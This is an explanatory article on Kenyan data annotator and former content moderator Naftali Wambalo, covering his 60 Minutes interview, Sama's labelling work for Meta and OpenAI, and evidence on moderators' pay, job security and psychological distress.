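# Naftali Wambalo: his data annotation and content moderation work in Nairobi and his public case for data workers

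## Who is Naftali Wambalo, and how did he come to work in AI?

Naftali Wambalo is a Kenyan mathematics graduate who worked in Nairobi for Sama, a California-based outsourcing firm. He labelled images and videos to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and he reviewed violent and sexual material from social media. On 24 November 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which he criticised the pay and psychological care. He is one of about 200 workers suing Sama and Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, the written companion to the broadcast.

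Little else about him is public, and almost all of it goes back to that one programme.

### Data work and the companies behind it

Data annotation, or data labelling, means attaching descriptions to images, video or text so that an AI system can learn from them. Software that has to recognise pedestrians, for example, needs many pictures in which someone has already marked the pedestrians. The annotator typically draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one and labels it. Training then adjusts the software until its predictions come close to the annotators' labels.

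Content moderators review users' posts and remove or restrict those that break a platform's rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) explains that users do not see murder and abuse in their feeds because someone else saw it first and took it down. Content moderation and data annotation can overlap. A person who labels violent posts as violent may be producing training material for a system that will detect such posts automatically, and CBS describes part of Wambalo's work in those terms. "Data worker" covers anyone paid for either job. CBS prefers "human in the loop", meaning a person whose labels or judgements help to train, check or correct an AI system.

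Technology companies seldom hire the people who do this work. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contract outsourcing firms that recruit, pay and manage the workers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites research by the Dutch non-profit SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of these intermediaries. Some run websites that pay independent contractors per task, while Sama has employees who work shifts in its offices.

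On paper the client is only a customer, but it can monitor the workers directly. A former Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace checked in at the Nairobi office at ten in the evening and worked through the night in Meta's software, while a Meta system logged her productivity and bathroom breaks. Arends writes that when the work ended, Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. Who is responsible for the workers is also a central question in the lawsuit Wambalo joined.

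Sama, formerly Samasource, sells training data for computer vision (software that interprets images) and for generative AI. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions, counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Sama's clients make self-driving cars, sell goods online or work in farming, robotics and media, and have included Meta, Microsoft, NASA, Sony, Verizon and Walmart. Sama presents itself as a "responsible AI" company and holds a B Corporation certificate, a private label for businesses that meet social and environmental standards. It stopped doing content moderation in March 2023.

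Sama's Nairobi business has shrunk since then. In April 2026 the company announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Kenya after Meta ended a major contract (Nzomo, 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*). That is roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted a few months earlier. Nzomo says the lost contract covered content moderation as well as annotation, which is hard to reconcile with Sama's exit from moderation three years before. Arends links the layoffs to work on Meta's camera glasses.

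### From a mathematics degree to Sama

Wambalo reportedly earned a college degree in mathematics, had trouble finding work, and then got a job with Sama in Nairobi. In the full transcript, Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, this account comes from the correspondent, Lesley Stahl, not from Wambalo himself. She says in her narration that he has the degree and that he "was elated to finally find work in an emerging field". When she turns to the job itself, he answers that he "did labeling for videos and images". The word "finally" is the only basis in the broadcast for the idea that he had searched for long. Stahl presumably learned these things from him, but she does not say how long he looked or what kind of job he wanted.

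She also does not say how he found Sama. One known route into the company is its own training scheme. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* describes a randomised trial, run with Sama, of 1,115 young people on low incomes. Sama's programme gave digital training to youth from underserved communities, and a second programme offered trainees job referrals. Nothing connects Wambalo with either programme.

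### Kenya's job market and the 67% figure

CBS cites an unemployment rate "as high as 67% among young people" to explain why a mathematics graduate would be glad of a labelling job. The figure is much older than the broadcast and does not match the official statistics.

Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, tested a trade unionist's claim that about 70% of Kenyans were unemployed. The nearest match it could find was an estimate by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, of 67% for Kenyans aged 15 to 34 in 2014. *Training offers hope as Kenya's youth face job crisis* (Njaaga, 2025) still gives that rate for the same ages, but credits it to the Federation of Kenya Employers, and gives a national rate of 12.7%.

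The official source is the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Quarterly Labour Force Report* (2023), which covers October to December 2022. It was still the latest official labour data in July 2024, according to Africa Check's *Kenya's beleaguered president Ruto chose a live interview to defend his record* (2024). The bureau counts people as unemployed if they have no work, have looked for it in the past four weeks and are available to start. A broader measure adds the "potential labour force", meaning people who are available but not looking, or looking but not available. The figures below add up the bureau's four age bands from 15 to 34.

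| Ages 15 to 34, late 2022 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, strict definition | 0.81 million of 9.98 million in the labour force | 8% |
| Unemployed plus potential labour force | 2.31 million of 11.48 million in the extended labour force | 20% |
| Not in education, employment or training | 3.50 million of 18.37 million in the age group | 19% |
| Without a job for any reason, students included | 9.20 million of 18.37 million in the age group | 50% |

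Even the last row, which counts every teenager still at school, falls well short of 67%. The share without a job reaches 70% among those aged 15 to 24 alone, but about three-quarters of those jobless young people were in education or training. The World Bank's series, in FRED's *Youth Unemployment Rate for Kenya*, gives 15.5% for 2024 and 7.3% for 2014, the year of the ILO estimate. The series covers a narrower age group, but that cannot explain the ninefold gap between 7.3% and 67%, so the 67% figure must use a much broader definition of being out of work, which CBS does not give. The figure is wrong as a measure of how many young Kenyans were looking for a job and could not find one in 2024.

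The low official rates are not very reassuring, though. James Gatungu, then director of production statistics at the bureau, told Africa Check that in an African setting "people don't just stay idle". They hawk goods or take other work they never trained for, and the survey counts them as employed. A mathematics graduate selling phone credit at a roadside would therefore not count as unemployed.

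Figures on graduate employment are more relevant to someone in Wambalo's position, but the evidence is thin because the bureau sorts its tables by age, not by education. Meg Whitman, the American ambassador to Kenya until November 2024, said that fewer than a third of the country's college graduates find a job that requires a degree, according to CBS News' *How Kenya became the "Silicon Savannah"*. Her figure is rough and unsourced, but it describes the problem better than 67% does. President William Ruto said in mid-2024 that close to four and a half million young people with degrees, certificates and diplomas had no jobs. Africa Check rated this incorrect because the 2019 census had found only 4.23 million Kenyans of any age, employed or not, with such qualifications.

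Ruto's government has looked to technology firms to provide some of the jobs Kenya needs. Officials promote the country as the "Silicon Savannah", and CBS reports that Ruto offered financial incentives on top of already lax labour laws. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, pledged $1 billion for Kenya's digital economy. Fairwork notes that Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services and wants to grow outsourcing firms such as Sama. It also notes that the national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 presents AI jobs as a remedy for youth unemployment. As of late 2025, Parliament was also considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations.

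Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist whom CBS interviewed, draws the opposite lesson from the same shortage of jobs. She argues that the workforce is so large and so desperate that companies can set whatever pay and conditions they like and someone will still take the job. Her argument depends only on many educated people having no better offer, not on the 67% figure, and Whitman's estimate would be enough to support it if it is roughly right. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* attributes Kenya's rise as a hub for data work to good internet access and widespread English, and adds that so many people have entered the market that finding work is increasingly difficult.

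### The job advertisements

In her narration for the *60 Minutes* report, Stahl says "the workers" told CBS they were tricked by advertisements for call-centre agents, who would assist a client's community and "help resolve inquiries empathetically". She does not name the company that placed the advertisements. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, another former Sama worker, says she was told she would be translating but found herself reviewing footage of dismembered bodies.

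Daniel Motaung, an earlier Sama moderator, made a similar complaint when he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in 2022. He claimed, among other things, that job advertisements failed to warn of the extreme content, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking*. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

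So the complaint rests on more than a single broadcast, but it is not an account of Wambalo's own recruitment. In the transcript he doesn't mention an advertisement, and the narrator describes him as pleased to be entering artificial intelligence. If that is accurate, it suggests he did not think he was joining a call centre. He does not say whether anyone warned him about the violent and sexual material.

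### One interview and its retellings

CBS published the interview as a video, CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour*, and as the companion article. Both are first-hand in that CBS met Wambalo in Nairobi and recorded him, but they are edited journalism and alternate a few sentences from him with narration and the words of other workers. They are good evidence of what he thinks of the job but include only a clause or two about his life before it.

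Later articles mostly repeat the broadcast. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions* credits *60 Minutes* and adds nothing about his background. It also slightly changes his remark about low pay for Kenyans, from "That idea has to end" in the transcript to "That has to stop". *What AI Jobs in Kenya Involve*, written for a Kenyan website under the pseudonym Ozymandias, also names the programme as its source.

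Only The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds to his biography. It reports that he first hoped to teach or do academic research, and that a saturated job market drove him into AI training. This is plausible for a mathematics graduate, but the undated article gives no source for it, and no earlier publication of the claim has come to light. Two details suggest that the article retells earlier coverage and is not based on a new interview. Its quotation from him about teaching AI "to think and act like humans" is a smoothed version of a line in the CBS broadcast, and it describes Gebrekidan, the worker who expected translation work, as a man, although CBS refers to her as "she". The teaching ambition is best treated as unconfirmed until a source appears.

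No other interview, talk or piece of writing by Wambalo has surfaced under that spelling or as Naphtali, Naftaly or Naftal. More public accounts are available from the two former Sama workers who appeared beside him. Gebrekidan (2024) published her own account, *Content moderation*, which dates her recruitment through Samasource to March 2021. Nathan Nkunzimana described the work in The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* well over a year before CBS met him.

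Wambalo's university, graduation year, dates at Sama, job titles and current work are unknown. It is also unclear whether Sama hired him to label images and later moved him to harmful content, or the other way round. CBS reported in November 2024 that Sama had terminated the harmful-content projects he worked on. Sama left content moderation in March 2023, so that part of his work had probably ended by then.

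## What work did he do, and how was it used to train AI?

Wambalo explained his image labelling clearly enough to show how it works. His work with violent and sexual material is harder to describe precisely because he didn't name the project or the client.

### Objects and faces

Wambalo gives the example of labelling furniture in a house, "this is a TV, this is a microwave", in Rev's transcript. Stahl says he and workers like him spent eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects and naming them. He also sorted faces by colour, as white, black or Asian, to teach the AI to "identify them automatically".

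To label a face, the annotator picks from a short list of categories. The label records how the face looks to the annotator, not how the person would describe themselves, so a model trained on these labels learns to reproduce annotators' guesses. Wambalo did not say who wanted the labels or why. The annotator's task would look the same whether a company used them to check that its software works equally well on everyone's face or to build software that sorts people by race.

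Stahl uses the programme's other examples, labelling pedestrians for self-driving cars and abnormalities in medical scans, to illustrate the industry, not to describe Wambalo's assignments. In the broadcast, she also names Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as customers of a worldwide workforce of millions before she introduces him. The written version by CBS News puts those names in a sentence about Wambalo, which makes them look like his own clients. CBS names only Meta and OpenAI as companies for which Sama hired workers.

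### From a drawn box to a trained model

A worker labeling a photograph of a living room might drag a rectangle 200 pixels wide and 100 high around the television, then pick "television" from a menu. The annotation software saves the rectangle's position along with the name.

In training, the model receives the photograph without the worker's answer and predicts a box and a name of its own. Say its box is the right size but sits 50 pixels too far to the right. A standard measure of how well the two boxes match is intersection over union:

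overlap score = area of intersection ÷ area of union

The boxes share an area of 150 × 100 = 15,000. Their union is 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, because the shared part counts only once. The score is 15,000 ÷ 25,000 = 0.6. Scores range from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Developers often accept anything above 0.5 as a correct detection, so this one would narrowly pass.

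The model also gives each possible name a probability, perhaps 70% for "television" and 20% for "microwave". Training combines the errors in the box and the name into a single number, the loss, and works out how much each of the model's internal settings contributed to it. It then changes every setting slightly to reduce the loss. If the box later lands only 10 pixels off, the overlap score is 19,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 0.9. A single photograph changes very little, so the model needs many examples of televisions, in different rooms and light, before it can reliably find one in an unlabelled picture.

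The worker's box counts as the correct answer throughout training, so if annotators habitually cut off the edge of the screen, training pushes the model towards cutting it off too. Time pressure is therefore a problem for the model's quality as well as for the workers, who told CBS that they often had only seconds for complicated labels.

### Labelling violence and moderating posts

A model that detects violence can learn in much the same way, without the boxes. A worker watches a clip and marks it "violent" or "not violent". The model, called a classifier, estimates the probability that the clip is violent. The loss is often the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the worker's answer. If the worker marked the clip violent, the loss is about 1.2 when the model's probability is 0.3 and about 0.2 when it is 0.8. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the probability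 up.

Labeling harmless clips, such as boxing matches and film stunts, matters just as much, because a model trained only on violent examples could classify everything as violent and never be wrong during training. The company then chooses a score threshold, for instance automatically removing anything above 0.9. A lower threshold catches more violent clips but also removes more harmless ones.

A content moderator decides whether a live post stays up or comes down. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who each work through a queue of posts. The image alone may be enough to judge nudity, but bullying often depends on the relationship between the people involved, and a racial slur may be an attack or a word that members of a group have reclaimed. The reviewer may receive extra context or pass the case to a specialist.

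Labelling a clip for a classifier does not necessarily affect any post, since the clip could be years old or already deleted. One wrong label among 100,000 barely changes a model, but one wrong moderation decision can leave a video of a killing online or delete somebody's legitimate post.

The same decision can still serve both purposes. In a November 2024 explanation of how it prioritises posts for review, Meta wrote that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Sama had left moderation by then. In January 2022, while Sama was still moderating, Meta described a system that learned from "millions of current pieces of content" instead of a fixed set of examples. That description did not mention reviewers' decisions, but it is consistent with the later account.

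### Which of these did Wambalo do?

CBS reports that Wambalo was assigned to train AI to recognise and "weed out" pornography, hate speech and excessive violence from social media. He said he saw killings, suicides, sexual acts with animals, and the physical and sexual abuse of children. When Stahl asked whether this went on all day, he answered, "Eight hours a day, 40 hours a week." He did not say for how many weeks or months. Stahl says the object labelling also took eight hours a day, so Wambalo probably did the two jobs at different times.

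Taken literally, CBS's description means that Wambalo labelled data for a classifier, but the lawsuit suggests that he moderated content. An Associated Press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya* describes a case filed by some 185 content moderators, which fits CBS's account of almost 200 workers suing Sama and Meta. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, describes the Sama moderators' job as reviewing violent or graphic material that Facebook and Instagram users had reported.

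CBS's wording may still be accurate, because companies do buy labels for disturbing material without asking the workers to moderate posts. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Pulitzer Center's *Meta Trains Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Paying Less Than a Dollar* describes Brazilians who did similar work for Meta on less graphic subjects, classifying material about floods, violence and politics to help build an automated system against disinformation.

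The simplest explanation is that Wambalo moderated Facebook posts and Meta used decisions like his to train its software. Both CBS's description and his place in the lawsuit would then be accurate. This is an inference, because no available source names his project.

### Sama's text-labelling project for OpenAI

Sama also labelled harmful text for OpenAI. The evidence does not support placing Wambalo on that project, though CBS mentions OpenAI often. The main account of the project is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four anonymous Sama employees.

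OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet and often produced violent, sexist and racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand, so OpenAI wanted a classifier to do it. The finished classifier could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and remove toxic passages from the training data of later models. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to both efforts.

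From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child abuse, murder, torture and suicide. About three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Junior "agents" did most of the labelling, and "quality analysts" checked it.

Three employees told Perrigo that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. Without breaks, 250 passages would leave a little over two minutes for each, and 70 would leave almost eight. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people take around four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a quota of 250 would have been feasible only if most passages were short.

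Some passages did not fit the categories. In March 2022 a worker had to label an explicit story that began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw shows no reply. A classifier cannot distinguish a guessed label from a clear one, so it learns from both in the same way.

In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered 1,400 images, some of them listed in a billing document under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such material, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened those images. Sama said the request for illegal content had come only after work began, and it cancelled all its work for OpenAI. Four employees said managers had instead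 attributed the cancellation to TIME's report that month on Sama's work for Facebook. Sama delivered the last labelled text to OpenAI in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

Techworker Community Africa identifies Richard Mathenge as a Sama team lead on the OpenAI work, but nobody identifies Wambalo as a member of the team. His own words also fit that work poorly, because he talks about what he "looked at" and the main OpenAI project consisted of reading.

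### How the work has changed

TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama now describes its core business as data annotation and model evaluation, which means testing how well a finished AI system performs. Until 2026, Sama's annotators also labelled video, images and speech for Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Workers told Swedish journalists that the footage showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Sama's annotators therefore still saw disturbing or intimate material after the company gave up content moderation, because ordinary labelling can include footage from cameras that people wear at home.

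Meta wants to use fewer outside moderators. Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over more of the enforcement of its rules in the next few years, and RTÉ quotes its promise to "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors". Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* explains that Meta considers AI better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that people would still handle decisions such as account appeals and reports to the police. If the plan works, software will do much of the work Wambalo says he did.

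The work may get harder for the moderators who remain, because language models now handle some of the easy decisions. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta as saying that these models already outperform people in "select policy areas". Meta also uses them to screen out some posts that almost certainly break no rules, which sensibly lets reviewers concentrate on likelier violations.

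It also makes automated scoring of moderators harsher. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) reports that software scores Kenyan moderators on tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance. Employers then use the scores to set shifts and bonuses, renew contracts and discipline people. A moderator under the pseudonym Vivian said that even disagreeing with an automated quality check could cost a worker money. Another, Aman, comes from Tigray in Ethiopia and had to judge posts about the war there. He said the system flagged very ambiguous material, which hurt moderators' scores and bonuses.

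Aman complains that the measure is flawed. If the software counts every decision as equally difficult, a moderator reviewing ambiguous war footage will look slower and less accurate than an equally skilled colleague who mostly sees spam.

AlgorithmWatch found its witnesses through direct outreach and a survey in Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. It does not say how many people responded, name the moderators' employer or include a company's reply. The witnesses' testimony is consistent with the monitoring that Grace, the former Sama worker, described to Arends. Wambalo did not tell CBS how Sama measured his own work.

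## What did he say was wrong, and how does the evidence compare?

On *60 Minutes* Wambalo complained about the pay, the psychological care and the conduct of the technology companies that buy the work. He also described how Sama rewarded workers for finishing quickly. His complaints concern labour standards and corporate responsibility, and there is no known statement by him about other risks of AI.

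### Pay

Wambalo gave the rate as $2 an hour before tax. In Rev's transcript, he objects mainly to the reasoning that "$2 is enough for you" because the worker is in Kenya, when the company would pay $30 for the job in the United States. The $30 is his illustration, not a documented American wage. Sama told the programme that it paid a fair wage for the region.

CBS News saw documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker. A worker earning $2 an hour would receive 16% of that.

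Some of the other $420 went to Sama's costs. Sama told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered infrastructure as well as the salaries and benefits of the labellers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. If OpenAI paid only for labellers' hours, the rate for each hour had to include a share of those other costs. Sama gave no breakdown, so its profit margin is unknown. The rate also comes from the text-labelling project. No available source puts Wambalo on that project or gives the rate Meta paid for moderation.

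Even so, a raise would have cost the client little. An extra $1 an hour, passed on in full, would have increased a $2 wage by half and the $12.50 OpenAI paid by 8%. Clients can leave if costs rise. Wako-Ojiwa told CBS that companies move to a neighbouring country when Kenyans push for protections, and *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta moved moderation work from Kenya to Ghana. But it is hard to believe that an 8% increase would decide such a move.

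Whether $2 was low for Nairobi depends on the comparison. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, put average pay at Sama's Nairobi centre at $301 a month, including benefits. They called this generous, at about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Perrigo found lower pay on the OpenAI project, where junior labellers earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, about $70 extra for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy.

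The table converts monthly pay to hourly pay by assuming 22 nine-hour days a month, the schedule that Atkin and colleagues describe.

| Pay | Dollars per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wambalo's figure | 2.00 | Before tax |
| Junior labellers for OpenAI, according to Perrigo | 1.32 to 1.44 | After tax |
| Quality analysts for OpenAI, according to Perrigo | Up to 2.00 | After tax |
| Sama's own range for the OpenAI project | 1.46 to 3.74 | After tax, job roles not given |
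| Average pay in Atkin and colleagues | About 1.52 | $301 a month, including benefits |
| Sama's lowest Kenyan salary from August 2025 | About 1.20 | $238 a month |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 | At the time of the OpenAI project |

Kenya has no single minimum wage. Atkin and colleagues put average pay at Sama, including benefits, at 2.5 times the minimum, which implies a minimum of about $120 a month, or 61 cents an hour. The legal minimum for a receptionist was more than twice that, roughly equal to Sama's average pay. Wambalo's $2 an hour was about a third above the receptionist's minimum, which is the closer comparison for an office job whose trainees needed English and a secondary-school certificate. By that standard the pay was ordinary, though it was low for a mathematics graduate.

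Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama paid above the legal minimum. But when Sama calculated a living wage, which should be enough for workers and their dependants to live decently, it left dependants out of the food costs. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month, still below independent living-wage estimates that include dependants. Workers told Fairwork that they lived "hand to mouth" and sometimes borrowed money. Gebrekidan told CBS that she had lived from paycheck to paycheck and saved nothing.

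Fairwork based its assessment on documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 current or recent workers. Sama took part but did not grant access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork recruited interviewees through unions, worker organisations and a public call. This may have attracted people with grievances, and Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample.

Fairwork scored Sama 5 out of 10 in 2023 and 3 out of 10 in 2025, but the drop does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 Sama first scored zero, then rose to 5 after Fairwork gave it points for promises, including one to pay a living wage. In 2025 Fairwork counted only changes already in practice, and it could not confirm that Sama had kept 7 of its 24 earlier promises. The initial zero is the score closest in time to Wambalo's moderation work, but it does not show that Sama broke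 the standards, because Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks proof that a standard was met.

The best evidence in Sama's favour is the randomised trial by Atkin and colleagues. They split 1,115 applicants for Sama's ten-day training course into three groups: 548 got the course and a referral for a job at Sama, 286 got the course alone, and 281 got neither. About two and a half years later, the people with a referral earned 37% more than those who got neither, whose average was 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points below the 30% rate in the group that got neither. They also had about 59% more savings, according to J-PAL's summary. Training alone did not raise earnings, so the benefit came from the job.

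Only about half of the people with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was roughly twice as large. Some of the gain came from longer hours. The referral group worked 22% more hours a week and earned about 12% more per hour (1.37 ÷ 1.22 = 1.12).

This is convincing evidence that a job at Sama was better than what poor young people in Nairobi could otherwise find. It does not refute Wambalo's complaint, because a job can be better than the local alternatives and still pay far less than the client could afford. The trial began in 2017 and involved tasks such as image tagging. Atkin and colleagues found that life satisfaction rose, but they did not measure trauma, so their results do not show the effects of reviewing violent material. The results also may not hold for a graduate with other prospects.

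### Speed and job security

Sama hired Wambalo, Nkunzimana and Gebrekidan by the project. They told CBS that Sama pushed them to work faster than the projects required, which Sama denied. Stahl asked whether workers who finished a six-month job in three months were paid for the other three, and Nkunzimana said no. Gebrekidan said they got KFC, and Wambalo said they got a thank-you, a bottle of soda and two pieces of chicken.

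At $2 an hour and 40 hours a week, six months' work pays $2,080 and three months' work pays $1,040. Workers who finished a six-month project in three months would therefore earn half as much, unless Sama had another project ready for them.

Whether Sama gained from this depends on how the client paid. OpenAI's contracts set an hourly rate, so finishing early would have cut Sama's income too, though it might have pleased the client. If the client had paid a fixed price for the whole job, Sama would have profited from finishing early. CBS does not say which arrangement applied to the projects these workers described.

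OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets. If that is true, Sama set the targets on that project. This would make the workers' complaint more plausible but would not prove it.

Fairwork found related problems after Sama had stopped doing content moderation. Workers said they sometimes had to work outside their paid hours to meet targets, correct errors and attend meetings. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count such activities as paid time. It also introduced software that sets daily targets from the team's average performance. This could keep targets realistic, but if a team speeds up to meet a target, its later targets may rise.

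The evidence on job security is mixed. Atkin and colleagues report an average stay of 25 months for entry-level workers in 2020, far longer than the contracts of days or weeks that Wako-Ojiwa described across the industry. But a worker can stay that long without having a secure job. One man told Fairwork he had worked at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts.

Workers call it being "benched" when they wait between contracts, without wages or benefits, for a possible renewal. As of October 2025, Sama offered no permanent contracts and paid no severance when it chose not to renew a fixed-term one. It had promised in 2023 to make one-year contracts the default but had not done so. It had, however, begun to match contract lengths to project lengths, which Fairwork counted as a significant improvement.

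Insecurity also makes complaining risky. Gebrekidan told CBS she had seen people fired for it, and workers told Fairwork they feared their contracts would not be renewed if they spoke up. Sama has since adopted a policy on the right to join a union and promised not to consider past complaints when deciding renewals. Fairwork gave Sama no points for management or worker representation, partly because it could not yet tell whether the promise worked and partly because Sama recognised no independent workers' body.

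The 1,108 redundancies of April 2026 had a different cause, the loss of the Meta contract. Most of the affected employees worked on the programme Meta had cancelled, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Staff After Meta Contract Exit*. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) reports that the work was due to end later that month and quotes Annepeace Alwala, Sama's country lead: "As is standard in our industry, client programs evolve."

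These workers were made redundant because a client left, not because they finished early, so the redundancies do not support the claim that Sama rushed its workers. They do show the weakness of tying contracts to projects, because a worker's job then lasts only as long as the client wants the work.

### Psychological care

Wambalo asked for qualified psychiatrists and psychologists "who know exactly what we are going through" and could help workers cope, and he agreed when Stahl suggested "trauma experts". Sama replied that "fully licensed professionals" had provided counselling. Both can be right, because a licensed counsellor may have no experience with people whose job includes watching killings, and workers under pressure to meet targets may have little time to see one.

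A similar dispute arose over counselling on the OpenAI project. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said counselling sessions were unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time.

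Abdelkadir and colleagues provide broader evidence. They surveyed 134 moderators in Africa and interviewed 15 of them. The survey used two standard questionnaires. CORE-10 has ten questions about distress during the past week, and a score above 20 indicates at least moderate-to-severe distress. SWEMWBS has seven questions about well-being, and higher scores indicate better well-being. The table shows the distress results alongside two comparison groups from earlier research.

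| Group | Average distress score | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 9.9 | Not given |
| 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas | 10.7 | Not given |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 17.2 | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 21.1 | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | 25.9 | 38 of 49 (78%) |
| All African respondents, including 7 from other platforms | 21.9 | 74 of 134 (55%) |

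The paper gives 47% as the share for all TikTok moderators, but that figure applies only to former moderators. The paper's counts for all TikTok moderators add up to 30 of 78, or 38%. Average well-being was also low, at 19.8 compared with 23.7 in the general population.

Former Meta moderators, some of whom had worked for Sama, are the group most like Wambalo, and they reported the most distress. Meta's platforms may not be the reason, because all the Meta respondents had left the job, whereas more than half of the TikTok respondents were still in it. When Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, the difference in distress between the two platforms was no longer significant.

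Distress did rise with exposure to harmful material, by about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale from rarely to several times a day. Former moderators who had found other work also scored about 4 points lower for distress than those who had not. So the material is probably only part of the problem, and losing the job may add to the distress.

All 15 interviewees found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. Some said that what they told a counsellor had reached their managers. One, a current TikTok moderator, calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day out of more than 200 on a shift. Another said most moderators could not afford a counsellor outside the company. A former Meta moderator asked for therapists trained in trauma, almost exactly what Wambalo wanted. However, Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a survey at an Asian outsourcing firm in which 61%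 of moderators said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard.

The survey has serious limits as evidence that moderation caused the distress. It relied on people's own answers, collected once, with no measurement from before they took the job. It recruited through private online groups of moderators, and distressed people may have been more likely to respond. The team also had a stake in the subject. It included former moderators, and one co-author, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, is almost certainly the former Sama worker of the same name who appeared beside Wambalo and is suing the same companies. Even so, current TikTok moderators in Africa scored well above the moderators surveyed elsewhere, so the number of former workers in the sample cannot explain the whole gap.

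None of this is enough to diagnose Wambalo, and the psychiatric evaluations prepared for the lawsuit are separate evidence. The survey makes his demand look reasonable, because people at other companies independently described the same fault in their counselling.

Fairwork cannot say whether Sama's counselling for moderators was adequate, because its first assessment came after that work had ended. It recorded later improvements for Sama's remaining staff. The company's illness and injury policy now covers mental health conditions caused by work. Wellness sessions now count as paid time, one of 22 changes that Fairwork lists as made or promised during the 2025 assessment. Workers on casual contracts still lacked the paid leave and private health insurance that Sama gave to workers on fixed-term contracts.

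### What the client companies should know

Stahl asked whether the companies behind Facebook and ChatGPT knew how the work affected people. Wambalo answered that "it's their job to know" because they provide the work. Gebrekidan said that they know but don't care. Meta and OpenAI told CBS that they were committed to safe working conditions, including fair wages and access to counselling. In the replies as CBS reports them, neither company explains how it checks those conditions.

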